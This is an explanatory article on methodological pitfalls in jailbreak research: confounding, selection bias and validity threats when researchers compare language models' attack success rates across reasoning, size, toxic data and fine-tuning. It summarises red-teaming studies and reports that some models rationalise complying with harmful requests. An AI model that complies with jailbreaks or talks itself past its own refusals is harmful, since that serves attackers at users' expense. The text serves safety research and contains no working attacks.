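# Confounding and spurious findings in studies of what makes language models unsafe

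## How the studies work and what they claim

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text of their own. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a safety-trained model comply with such a request. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, harmful outputs have become harder to get, but users still sometimes get them by rewording a request or splitting it into parts.

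Some language models behave unsafely more often than others, and many researchers have tried to explain why. Suspected causes include the size of the model, training in step-by-step reasoning, toxic text in the training data, and later training on data that looks harmless. The answers matter in practice because developers can change most of these factors. For instance, developers commonly filter toxic text out of their data, and they would need to reconsider this if toxic text turned out to make models safer.

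A claim about what makes a language model unsafe can be false even when every number behind it is right. The mistake is usually in how the study infers a cause from those numbers.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, which for a leading model takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but hasn't yet been trained to behave like an assistant. That happens in post-training, much of which is fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset that the developer has chosen for a purpose, such as a set of good answers to users' questions.

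Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model which requests to refuse. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of why safety training fails, describes a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. An attack therefore combines a harmful request with a modification, and both vary between research groups. The set of requests and modifications that a group uses is its attack suite.

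### One study from start to finish

In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) investigated whether reasoning models are easier to attack. Developers train these models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. The extra steps might help a model recognise a harmful request, or they might give an attacker more to exploit.

The researchers first chose three pairs of models that anyone can download, each with one reasoning model and one ordinary one. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (both from the Chinese company Alibaba), and Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. (The number before the B is how many billions of parameters a model has. Parameters are the adjustable values that training sets.) They then recorded the property of interest, which here was whether or not each model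 was a reasoning model.

The study's attack suite consisted of 35 probes from garak, a toolkit for security tests of language models. The probes came from seven classes, including role-play prompts (17 of the 35), requests for malicious software, and an automated search for prompts that work. The study sampled each probe three times per model because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different tries.

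A judge, which can be a person or a program, then decides whether each response counts as harmful. Here the judge was garak, and only full compliance counted as a successful attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeed, and a high ASR means the model is vulnerable.

| Pair | ASR, ordinary model | ASR, reasoning model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39.14% | 34.94% | −4.20 |
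| Qwen | 38.83% | 39.08% | +0.25 |
| Llama | 58.64% | 53.50% | −5.14 |
| Average | 45.53% | 42.51% | −3.02 |

Finally, Krishna and colleagues concluded that the reasoning models were slightly more robust on average, and that reasoning together with "related alignment refinements" had brought "a modest robustness gain". They also stressed that the average hides large differences between attacks. The automated search succeeded 63% of the time on reasoning models and 31% on ordinary ones, while one kind of code injection succeeded 4% and 33% of the time, respectively.

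*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sorts statements about ASRs by how much they assert. The statement that one group of models scored 42.51% and the other 45.53% is descriptive, because it only summarizes these particular attempts. The claim that the group with the lower ASR would also do better on other attacks of the same sort is inferential. The claim that this group is safer is evaluative, and it assumes that the ASR is a good indicator of safety.

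The last two claims rest on an estimand, the exact quantity the researchers want to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand for an ASR as the probability that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success, a population of harmful requests, and conditions such as what the attacker knows and can do. Researchers can't observe this probability directly, so they use a finite list of requests to represent the population and a judge, usually another model, to decide which attacks succeed. The judge makes mistakes. Comparing two ASRs that rest on different definitions or conditions is like comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

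A study that reports a "robustness gain" from reasoning also claims that the reasoning training caused the difference. How well the study can support that claim depends a good deal on who did the training.

### Three kinds of study

Krishna and colleagues compared released models and trained none of their own. This is the cheapest way to do this research, and such studies can be very large. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) covers 32 models from thirteen families (sets of models that share a developer and central parts of their training), using 56 jailbreak techniques and 4.6 million calls to the models. The three safest were all reasoning models, and the paper attributes their safety to the reasoning.

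Others have compared released models by size. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that the attack success rate (ASR) falls steeply as models get larger. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) ran 250 prompts on each of seven models and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR. Larger models tended to do better, but if size made no difference, a correlation at least that strong would turn up about one time in eight. They conclude that size does not predict robustness. That seems too strong, because with only seven models, a real relationship of that strength would often miss statistical significance.

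In all these comparisons, the researchers use existing models. Other people decided which models would be large or would get reasoning training, and made many other decisions at the same time.

In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers control at least the last step of training. They take a finished model, train copies of it on different datasets, and attack the copies. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how much written-out reasoning the safety examples contained. Short or formulaic reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning. Examples with no reasoning either failed to improve safety or made the model reason worse. Model size and developer can't explain differences between copies of the same model.

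Researchers have to pretrain models to learn what a property of the pretraining data does. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did so with a small, one-billion-parameter model in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose content they treated as almost entirely toxic, raising the posts' share of the data from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained the model twice on each mixture, with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's controlled randomness). Each run took less than twelve hours on 16 chips, which is far from the scale of training a commercial model.

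Li and colleagues then tried an automated attack with 200 harmful requests on models trained with 0% and 10% toxic text. Without a safeguard, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the one with toxic text. With strong steering, a method that shifts a model's internal signals away from toxicity while it writes, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. So the toxic text made almost no difference without steering and seemed to help with it. Li and colleagues list "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data among their contributions. One small model is too little support for that claim, even though most of their evidence concerns how often the models produced toxic text rather than jailbreaks. They are more careful in their closing pages, where they treat the choice of data as an empirical question.

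*Deep Ignorance* (2025) points to a second group with the same finding. After filtering and safety training, that group's models were sometimes less robust to certain attacks than models without the filtering. But filtering out a specific body of dangerous scientific knowledge does seem to give lasting protection, so the effect evidently depends on the kind of filtering.

### What it means to make a model unsafe

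The interesting sentence in each of these studies has the form "property X makes models easier (or harder) to jailbreak". König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give sentences like that an exact meaning. They start from the training recipe, by which they mean everything the developer controls: the data, the architecture, the settings, the random seeds. A treatment is a change to the recipe. Its effect is

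τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the recipe, a is the treatment, and y is the outcome, for instance the ASR. The term y(a) is the outcome if the developer trains with the change, and y(∅) is the outcome without it. E stands for the expected value, because one recipe does not always give the same model. The treatment effect is therefore the expected ASR of a recipe with the treatment, minus the expected ASR of that same recipe without it. (Strictly speaking, a fixed recipe has a fixed seed, so the only variation left is what the developer can't control. Someone who wants to know about a dataset and not about one seed will want to average over seeds as well.)

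For the Llama pair, ψ is Meta's recipe for its 70-billion-parameter model and a is the addition of reasoning training. Krishna and colleagues have one observation of y(∅), which is 58.64%. To observe y(a), they would need Meta's model with reasoning training added and nothing else changed. Instead, they have a 49-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, with a result of 53.50%. Nobody can work out from the 5.14-point gap between these two models how much the reasoning training contributed.

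The difference in average ASR between two groups of models can be large even when the treatment effect is zero, as an invented example shows. Suppose developer A does little safety training, so that all its models have an ASR of 60%, and developer B does a lot, so that all its models have an ASR of 20%. Reasoning training has no effect on ASR at either company. Developer A releases three reasoning models and one ordinary one, and developer B releases one reasoning model and three ordinary ones. Averaging over these eight models gives 50% for the reasoning models and 30% for the rest, so "reasoning models have higher ASRs" is true of this sample even though the treatment effect is zero for every recipe in it.

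The effect of a treatment also depends on the rest of the training recipe, ψ in the formula, so the same treatment can have an effect in one recipe and none in another. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) made six versions of a base model that differed in the last stretch of pretraining, which for one version focused on safety, and gave all six the same post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, none of the other five differed significantly from the safety version in how often it refused harmful requests. After a further round of training on preferences between answers, the safety version refused significantly more often than four of the five. Whether safety text late in pretraining makes a model refuse more therefore depends on the training that follows.

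### Four ways for the claim to fail

Moving from a measured attack success rate (ASR) to a causal claim takes four steps, and each can go wrong separately. König and colleagues match each step with a kind of validity from the social sciences.

| Validity | What it requires | How a finding fails | Jailbreak example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | The estimate is close to the value that unlimited data would give | Chance | With steering, the gap that Li and colleagues found comes to 15 requests out of 200 |
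| Internal | The treatment caused the difference | Confounding | The reasoning model in the Llama pair is also smaller and comes from another company |
| External | The effect holds for the recipe that matters | Failure to carry over | The automated search did better on DeepSeek's reasoning model than on its partner, but worse on the Llama one |
| Construct | The treatment and outcome are the ones in the question | Measuring the wrong thing | A garbled answer that helps nobody counts as a success because it is not a refusal |

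Chance is the most familiar of these. A gap of 15 requests in 200 could well be due to chance, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

More data corrects that kind of error, but it does not remove the effect of a confounder, which is something that influences both the treatment and the outcome, so that they go together without one causing the other. In the invented example, the confounder is the developer, who decides both how many reasoning models to release and how much safety training to do. Another million attacks on the same eight models would only measure the misleading 20 points more precisely. Some researchers acknowledge that their design has this problem. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares branches of one model family and notes that they differ in training data and objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the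 effect of reasoning training.

Even a clean experiment's result may not generalize to other models. Li and colleagues set the share of toxic text themselves, so no developer's habits can confound their result, but it comes from a model with one billion parameters. Averages across model families can also hide large differences between them. Under the automated search, the ASR rose by an average of 32 percentage points across three pairs of models, but it rose from 3.7% to 81.5% in the DeepSeek pair and from 40.7% to 81.5% in the Qwen pair, and fell from 48.1% to 25.9% in the Llama pair.

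König and colleagues distinguish construct validity from external validity, which is easy to confuse with it. External validity concerns whether the answer to a question holds under a different training recipe, while a failure of construct validity means that the study is answering a different question. This can happen when a study substitutes one treatment for another. Researchers who study whether models leak private data often fine-tune on the data because pretraining costs too much. But fine-tuning goes over the data several times, whereas a model tends to forget examples it saw once, early in pretraining, so fine-tuning exaggerates the leak. For the same reason, fine-tuning a model on toxic text is a doubtful way to find out what toxic text does in pretraining.

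Most jailbreak research equates safety with refusal when it measures outcomes, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that other researchers increasingly question this. They point out that one could define an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, so a precise measurement does not show that the definition is sound.

The unit of measurement can also change a finding, such as whether small models are more sensitive to jailbreaks than large ones. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, rewriting a harmful request as a jailbreak raises the attack success rate (ASR) by many more percentage points for small models than for large ones (59 points for a model with half a billion parameters). But the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise by a factor of roughly 6 to 18 for all twelve models, with little difference between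 small and large.

### How often a model breaks, and on which prompts

The outcome discussed so far is the ASR, which is one number per model, but researchers also draw conclusions about which attacks work on a model. Two models that each fail on 50 of 100 prompts have the same ASR, but there may be no prompt on which both fail. Krishna and colleagues report both outcomes. The 3-point advantage for reasoning models concerns how often attacks succeed, and the 32-point disadvantage under the automated search concerns which attacks succeed.

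In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three base models on each of 25 datasets. They then safety-trained two copies of each base model on the same examples in different orders, producing 150 models of one billion parameters each. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt.

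The average of those rates over all prompts measures how often a model breaks. To study which prompts break it, they correlated the rates of two models across the prompts. A correlation of 1 means that the rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, and 0 means that they have no such relation. The correlation ignores the overall level, so two models correlate at 1 even if one breaks exactly half as often as the other on every prompt. A treatment could therefore halve the ASR without changing which prompts break the model most often.

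The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models broke, though the 95% interval runs from 12% to 70%, so the true share could be modest. It made little difference to which prompts broke them. On that measure, two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984, two from different runs on the same dataset at 0.811, and two trained on different datasets at 0.779.

Suppose someone trains one model on a new dataset, finds that certain prompts break it, and blames the dataset. These results suggest that a model from another run on the same data would often break on different prompts. A claim that the dataset makes models break more often is more likely to hold up, although it too needs more than one run. Chang and colleagues used small models, one general approach to post-training, and ordinary pretraining corpora, so a more extreme treatment might have a clearer effect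 on which prompts break a model. Still, each released model in a comparison like the one by Krishna and colleagues comes from a single pretraining run, and some of the apparent effect of reasoning in their results by attack class may be due to those particular runs.

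## Confounding when released models are compared

Comparisons of released models are especially exposed to confounding, because developers don't hand out reasoning training by lot.

### When two groups are comparable

Now suppose developer A is more careful than developer B, so all of A's models have an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, while all of B's have 60%. Reasoning training has no effect on ASR. A has released four reasoning models and one ordinary model, and B has released one reasoning model and four ordinary ones.

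| | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 4 models at 20% | 1 model at 20% |
| Developer B | 1 model at 60% | 4 models at 60% |
| Average | 28% | 52% |

Reasoning models look 24 points safer here, but they looked 20 points less safe in the earlier invented example, where the careless developer made most of the reasoning models. The true effect is zero in both cases.

A little algebra separates the effect from the rest. As before, y(a) is a model's ASR with reasoning training and y(∅) its ASR without. Let R = 1 for the models that had the training and R = 0 for the others. Then

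E[y | R=1] − E[y | R=0] = E[y(a) − y(∅) | R=1] + (E[y(∅) | R=1] − E[y(∅) | R=0])

The first term on the right is the effect of the training on the models that received it. The term in brackets is the difference the two groups would have shown without the training. In the example, the effect is 0 and the term in brackets is 28 − 52 = −24 points, which is the whole gap.

The groups are exchangeable if the potential outcomes y(a) and y(∅) are independent of which models got the treatment. In that case the bracket is zero and the gap equals the effect. König and colleagues define confounding as a violation of exchangeability, and they stress that observational data alone can't show whether the groups are exchangeable. This is because the formula includes E[y(∅) | R=1], the ASR that the reasoning models would have had without their reasoning training, which nobody has measured.

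Knowing how the models were made can help. Someone who knows that the developer is the only confounder in the example can compare reasoning models with ordinary ones separately for A (20% against 20%) and B (60% against 60%). Averaging the two differences, each weighted by the developer's share of the models, gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0, which is correct. This method, which statisticians call adjustment, requires a record of who made each model, and each developer must have made both kinds. If A made only reasoning models and B only ordinary ones, the gap would be 40 points, and no calculation on these models could separate the developer's effect from that of reasoning.

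### Chance and selection

More data reduces errors from chance, but it doesn't fix confounding or selection bias, a separate problem that arises when a model's inclusion in a study depends on both the treatment and the outcome. For example, a set of 100 models might contain 25 safe reasoning models, 25 unsafe reasoning models, 25 safe non-reasoning models and 25 unsafe non-reasoning models, so that reasoning and safety are unrelated. If a model becomes popular only when it reasons or is safe, and researchers test only popular models, they exclude the 25 unsafe non-reasoning models. Every non-reasoning model in the study is then safe, but only half of the reasoning models are, so reasoning looks dangerous even though nothing influenced both reasoning and safety. Researchers could fix this by sampling from all 100 models, but not by adding more popular ones.

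Most comparisons cover models that anyone can download, which are also a selected sample. Whether this selection distorts the result depends on why developers release some models and not others, and outsiders mostly have to guess the reasons.

### What else differs between released models

The developer is the most obvious confounder. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) looked for efficient ways to forecast a model's attack success rate (ASR), using 82 models from 24 providers. One baseline was the average ASR of the same provider's other models. It was harder to beat than the average of all models, so knowing who developed a model helps predict how easily it can be jailbroken. But the developer explains only part of the variation, since a method that combined a handful of test prompts with data on similar models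 did better.

Helm and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-3-4B 100 different system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). Its attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. So two released models can have very different attack success rates merely because someone ran them with different system prompts.

Release date matters because many things change at once over time. König and colleagues give an example from outside safety, where newer models need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures might explain this, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data to the benchmarks. Safety training also changes. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, the attack success rate of a Mistral model from December 2025 was 40.2% lower than that of one from September 2023. Reasoning models are mostly recent, so they benefit from any general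 improvement. But newer models aren't always safer. In the same study, three models from 2025 with reasoning ability did worse than a small Llama model from July 2024.

The base model a developer starts from can also confound the comparison. In the Qwen pair that Krishna and colleagues tested, the ordinary model is specialized for programming, which could affect how it handles a request for malicious software.

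The most important confounder is probably safety data, meaning how many examples of refusals a model was trained on, of what kind, and at what stage. Outsiders also know less about it than about any other confounder. Analysts can adjust only for what someone has documented, and König and colleagues note that developers commonly leave out the mix of training data even when they publish the model. The developer's name is only a rough proxy for safety data, because a company's practice changes between releases. Adjusting for every confounder at once doesn't work either, because there are only a few dozen models, and after splitting them by developer, date, size and base model, hardly any two are left to compare.

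### The three safest models

The three safest of the 32 models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. All three are reasoning models, which, according to the abstract, "substantiates the significant advantage" of reasoning and self-reflection for safety.

The three safest models are all reasoning models, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds that reasoning makes models safer. Going by the paper's list, 18 of the 32 models can reason, either always or on request, so three chosen at random would all be reasoning models about one time in six. Two of the three safest models also share a developer and much of their recipe, so they hardly count as separate cases. Reasoning models are also among the most vulnerable. The three most vulnerable families were Mistral-v0.3, ByteDance's Seed-OSS and the models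 distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and of these only the Mistral family consists of models that don't reason.

All three winners are also mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network is active for any given piece of text. The researchers decline to attribute the result to this design because safety data, training methods and safety efforts are "not directly comparable" across the models. That is a good reason, and it applies equally to attributing the result to reasoning. The researchers also interpret the large gaps between model families as a sign of how much each company invests in safety research, which is a rival explanation for the result.

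Adjusting for the developer would not make the claim sound, because the sample has no non-reasoning OpenAI model to compare with GPT-OSS. Release date is also confounded with model type, since all 18 reasoning models came out in 2025, while nine of the 14 non-reasoning models came out in 2023 or 2024.

Each model's score on a dataset of harmful requests was its highest ASR under any of several attack settings. A model with one mode faced five settings, while a hybrid model, which can answer with or without reasoning, faced four attack settings in each mode, or eight in total. Taking the maximum over more settings can raise a score but cannot lower it, which puts hybrid models at a disadvantage. GPT-OSS is a hybrid model, so OpenAI's models ranked where they did despite it.

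But the rule has an odd consequence. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the ASR of GPT-OSS-120B under the strongest attack was 0% with full reasoning and 35.2% in the fast mode, which is meant to skip it. The maximum keeps the second number. To some extent, then, the ranking that supposedly demonstrates the value of reasoning measures how well GPT-OSS holds up with its reasoning turned down. (The researchers didn't manage to turn it off entirely: GPT-OSS-20B went on writing out its thoughts in the fast mode.)

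The same paper contains three much better comparisons, each between a reasoning model and an ordinary one that a developer had made from the same base model. The reasoning versions were generally easier to jailbreak. They tended to do better only under response-prefix attacks, which interfere with the start of the model's response, and in the Ministral pair the ordinary version was safer against every type of attack. Response-prefix attacks were usually the most successful in the study, so they largely determine how models rank by worst case. This gives some support to a narrower version of the researchers' claim, that reasoning may well limit the damage in the worst case even if it doesn't help against more ordinary jailbreaks.

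Another close comparison involves distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek had trained several Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text from its R1 model, and in the overall ranking these did consistently worse than the original Qwen and Llama models. Under one kind of attack, the success rate on AdvBench rose from 7.9% for Llama-3.1-70B to 58.6% for its distilled version. Comparing models with the same starting point is better than ranking unrelated models, but the extra training still changed several things at once. It taught the model to reason, altered its general way of answering and may have overwritten some of Meta's safety training. Nobody compared a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained for equally long on text without reasoning, which would help to separate these effects.

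The closest comparison tests one finished model with its reasoning switched on and off. The following attack success rates (ASRs) come from SorryBench, a set of about 9,200 prompts, many of them jailbreaks.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, judging the answer | Reasoning on, judging answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79% | 11.48% | 15.63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03% | 13.30% | 21.88% |
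| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47% | 9.25% | 15.43% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92% | 9.12% | 12.31% |
| Average | 9.30% | 10.79% | 16.31% |

The researchers count a response as unsafe if either the written-out reasoning or the final answer contains harmful content. Under this rule, reasoning lowers the safety score by 7 points on average. If only the answer counts, the drop is 1.5 points. Which rule is right depends on whether users can see the reasoning, but the first rule gives models that reason an additional way to fail. The judge adds to the imbalance because, as the researchers report, it sometimes flags reasoning that merely discusses a harmful request before refusing it.

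Even the 1.5-point difference depends on which models are in the table. Judged by their answers, the three Qwen models got worse with reasoning, by 3.9 points on average, and GLM-4.5-Air got better by 5.8. Weighting families equally, rather than models, changes the average from 1.5 points worse with reasoning to 0.9 points better. With only two families, neither average means much. The opposite effects in the two families are more informative, and the researchers acknowledge them later, concluding that the benefits of reasoning against prompt attacks vary with the model and the dataset.

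### Correlations among small models

A larger sample lets researchers examine several properties at once. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions and twelve methods, including asking directly. They correlated the ASRs with five factors: the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, and its scores on benchmarks of general knowledge, instruction-following and reasoning. They applied a statistical correction because this involved 65 statistical tests.

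Model size had almost no relation to the average attack success rate (a rank correlation of +0.11). Models with higher general knowledge scores complied less often with plain harmful requests (−0.71) but more often with a sophisticated attack spread over several turns of conversation (+0.54). Models trained on more text also complied less often with plain requests (−0.49), but the amount of training text had no clear relation to how often they complied with the attack over several turns (+0.14).

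The correlation of −0.71 could arise even if knowledge does nothing to make a small model safer, because a company that can afford to make a small model knowledgeable can usually also afford to train it thoroughly for safety. The families that resisted plain requests include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-3, whereas those that mostly complied include TinyLlama, Dolly and MobiLlama.

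The +0.54 correlation is more convincing as a causal effect, because it's hard to see how a rich developer's safety training would make its models *more* vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that weak models can't follow a complicated attack. They checked how relevant the responses were and found that the model families that seemed to resist complex attacks gave the least relevant ones, which is the kind of outside evidence needed to interpret a correlation causally.

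Adjustment can also go wrong when the data for it exist. Larger models generally follow instructions better, and this may be why they are easier to fool. If so, an analyst who controls for instruction-following when estimating the total effect of size will remove part of that effect. The analyst can't tell from a table of numbers whether a variable is a confounder or a step between cause and outcome.

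The near-zero correlation for size deserves a second look as well, because pooling the families hides a good deal. Here are the average ASRs for models of increasing size within four series:

| Series | Sizes (parameters) | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM | 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion | 35%, 51%, 59% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion, 3 billion | 29%, 39% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 4 billion | 45%, 41% |
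| StableLM-2 | 1.6 billion, 12 billion | 68%, 51% |

The 12-billion-parameter StableLM is one of two larger models that Wang and colleagues added as a baseline. Larger models were clearly easier to break in two of these series and harder to break in StableLM-2. A pooled correlation near zero could mean that size has no effect in any series, or that it has substantial effects that cancel out.

König and colleagues describe a basic tension in research on released models. Pooling model families gives a more precise average effect, but that average may not describe any one family. Estimating the effect within each family requires many models per family, and most have only a few.

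Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They call their analysis "largely observational" and note that models within a family often differ in ways the developer hasn't disclosed. They also don't treat the good results of the Phi-3 models, which trained on carefully selected text, as a test of data quality, because those models differ from Llama in architecture and safety training too. Their most informative comparisons keep nearly everything fixed. For example, MiniCPM-2B's ASR on plain requests rose from 19% after supervised fine-tuning to 46% after a further round of training on preferences between answers. Even here, they suspect the increase came from the content of the preference data, which may have rewarded helpfulness without covering safety, rather than from the training method itself.

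### Why studies of reasoning disagree

Researchers have published opposite conclusions about reasoning and safety since early 2025, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) still describes it as unclear whether longer thinking helps models resist manipulation. This is partly because "reasoning" refers to different treatments, such as letting an already trained model think before it answers and training a model to reason, and a result about one can't contradict a result about the other.

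For the first treatment, researchers can keep the model the same, so neither the developer nor the safety data can confound the comparison. The results still conflict. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports that the company's o1 models became more robust the longer they thought. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that models are easier to jailbreak in thinking mode. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) finds that models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests in both modes, but comply more often under attack in thinking mode.

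Differences between the attacks explain some of the disagreement over whether reasoning makes models more robust. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also helps smaller open models, as long as it stays hidden from the attacker. When the attacker could see the reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) similarly suggests that the whole dispute arises because studies with unfavorable results for reasoning often use attacks designed for reasoning models, while studies with favorable results use general ones.

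*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested every model on the same jailbreak prompts. Reasoning helped GPT-OSS, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air resist them, but it made the Qwen3 models and Huawei's openPangu more vulnerable. How a developer trained a model evidently affects whether reasoning makes it safer.

The evidence is more consistent on the second treatment, training a model to reason. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. For models made by distillation, the share of adversarial requests that elicited harm rose from 20% to 80%. Kini and colleagues judged only final answers, so harmful reasoning text can't account for the rise. However, their headline chart makes their case look stronger than it is. It shows a decline in six areas of trustworthiness but takes the results from different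 training methods, and for toxicity and stereotyping it uses the method with the largest decline.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the reasoning. The researchers trained each of three base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with correct solutions. One version of the data included long exploratory reasoning before each solution, and the other left it out. The problems and final solutions were identical in both versions and unrelated to safety. The attack success rate on harmful requests rose substantially for all three models when the training data included the reasoning, and much less when it didn't.

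Ren and colleagues also counted how often a model's response included a justification for answering, such as that the request was "for educational purposes". This happened in 67% of responses after training with the reasoning, 31% after training without it and 6% before any training. They conclude that problem-solving habits in the reasoning text cause the loss of safety, because a model that has learned to get round obstacles treats its own refusal as another obstacle. This is plausible, but the version with reasoning also contains far more text per example, so the amount of additional training could be the cause instead.

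Ren and colleagues did not give their models safety training afterwards, which a company normally would, so none of this shows that reasoning models as a class are less safe. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), training on harmless reasoning problems weakened the models' refusals, but training on a small amount of reasoning data about safety restored them for plain harmful requests and against several kinds of attack. Refusals recovered less fully against a collection of nearly 5,000 jailbreak tactics.

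Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in small models that other groups had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 29%. Two others of the same size, whose training had included reasoning about safety, averaged 7% and 2%. A study that recorded only whether a model reasons would group all three together. Different teams made them, so they may differ in more than their safety data. Still, the gap of over 20 points between such similar models is larger than most of the effects that comparisons of released models attribute to reasoning.

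## Confounding inside fine-tuning experiments

When researchers fine-tune copies of one model, the copies share a developer, a release date and a base model, so any difference between them must come from the data, the training settings or chance. But researchers usually want to attribute the difference to one property of the data, such as its toxicity, and real datasets differ in several properties at once.

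### What comes along with a dataset

The harmless fine-tuning datasets in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) show how large the other differences can be.

| Dataset | Content | Training examples | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 12,750 | 676 |
| Science10k | Science questions with reasoning | 8,500 | 339 |
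| GSM8K | School mathematics | 7,473 | 288 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false questions about a passage | 9,064 | 4.38 |
| ARC | Multiple-choice science | 2,201 | 1 |

(The paper gives these lengths in tokens, the word pieces that models process, but an average of 4.38 for answers that are always "True" or "False" only makes sense in characters.)

The amount of training also differs, because Alpaca has more examples. With five passes through the data and 16 examples per training step, Alpaca takes about 3,980 steps and ARC about 690. If the Alpaca model turned out less safe than the ARC model, the cause could be the topics, the longer answers or the extra training.

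A fine-tuning dataset is a bundled treatment, meaning that it introduces several possible causes at once. Because researchers choose the dataset themselves, they can soundly conclude that "fine-tuning on Alpaca made this model less safe." The broader claim that "general instructions make models less safe" attributes the effect to one part of the bundle, so it requires a comparison in which only that part changes.

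Answer length is one property that is easy to miss. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked harmless examples by how unusual they were. They found that the ranking mostly reflected answer length, which by itself affected how much safety a model lost.

### Choosing toxic data and setting its toxicity

Suppose a researcher collects datasets from internet forums and news sites and fine-tunes a copy of the same model on each. Forum text leads to an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% and news text to 20%, regardless of toxicity. Forums supply 90% of the toxic datasets and 10% of the nontoxic ones. The average ASR is then 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38% for toxic datasets and 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 20 = 22% for nontoxic ones. Toxicity seems to add 16 points, but the whole difference arises because more of the toxic datasets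 come from forums.

If the researcher could set each dataset's toxicity without changing its source, forums would supply half of the toxic datasets and half of the others, and both groups would average 30%.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, call these two procedures conditioning and intervening. Let M be the measured result, D the dataset, T the set of all datasets with the property of interest, and a the source of the data. Then

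Conditioning: E[M | D ∈ T] = Σₐ E[M | a, D ∈ T] · Pr(a | D ∈ T)

Intervening: E[M | do(D ∈ T)] = Σₐ E[M | a, D ∈ T] · Pr(a)

The "do" marks an intervention. The two lines differ only in how they weight the sources. Conditioning gives more weight to sources that tend to produce the property, while intervening leaves the mix of sources unchanged.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested how much this matters on artificial languages, because the tasks in natural text are hard to separate. Each language came from an automaton, a small machine that generates strings of symbols by moving at random between states. They asked how many occurrences of a symbol a language model needs to learn to use it. For the conditioning version, they created 952 automata with 50 states each, generated strings without controlling how often the symbol appeared, and counted its occurrences. For the intervening version,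 they took 97 of the automata and forced the number of occurrences to an exact value.

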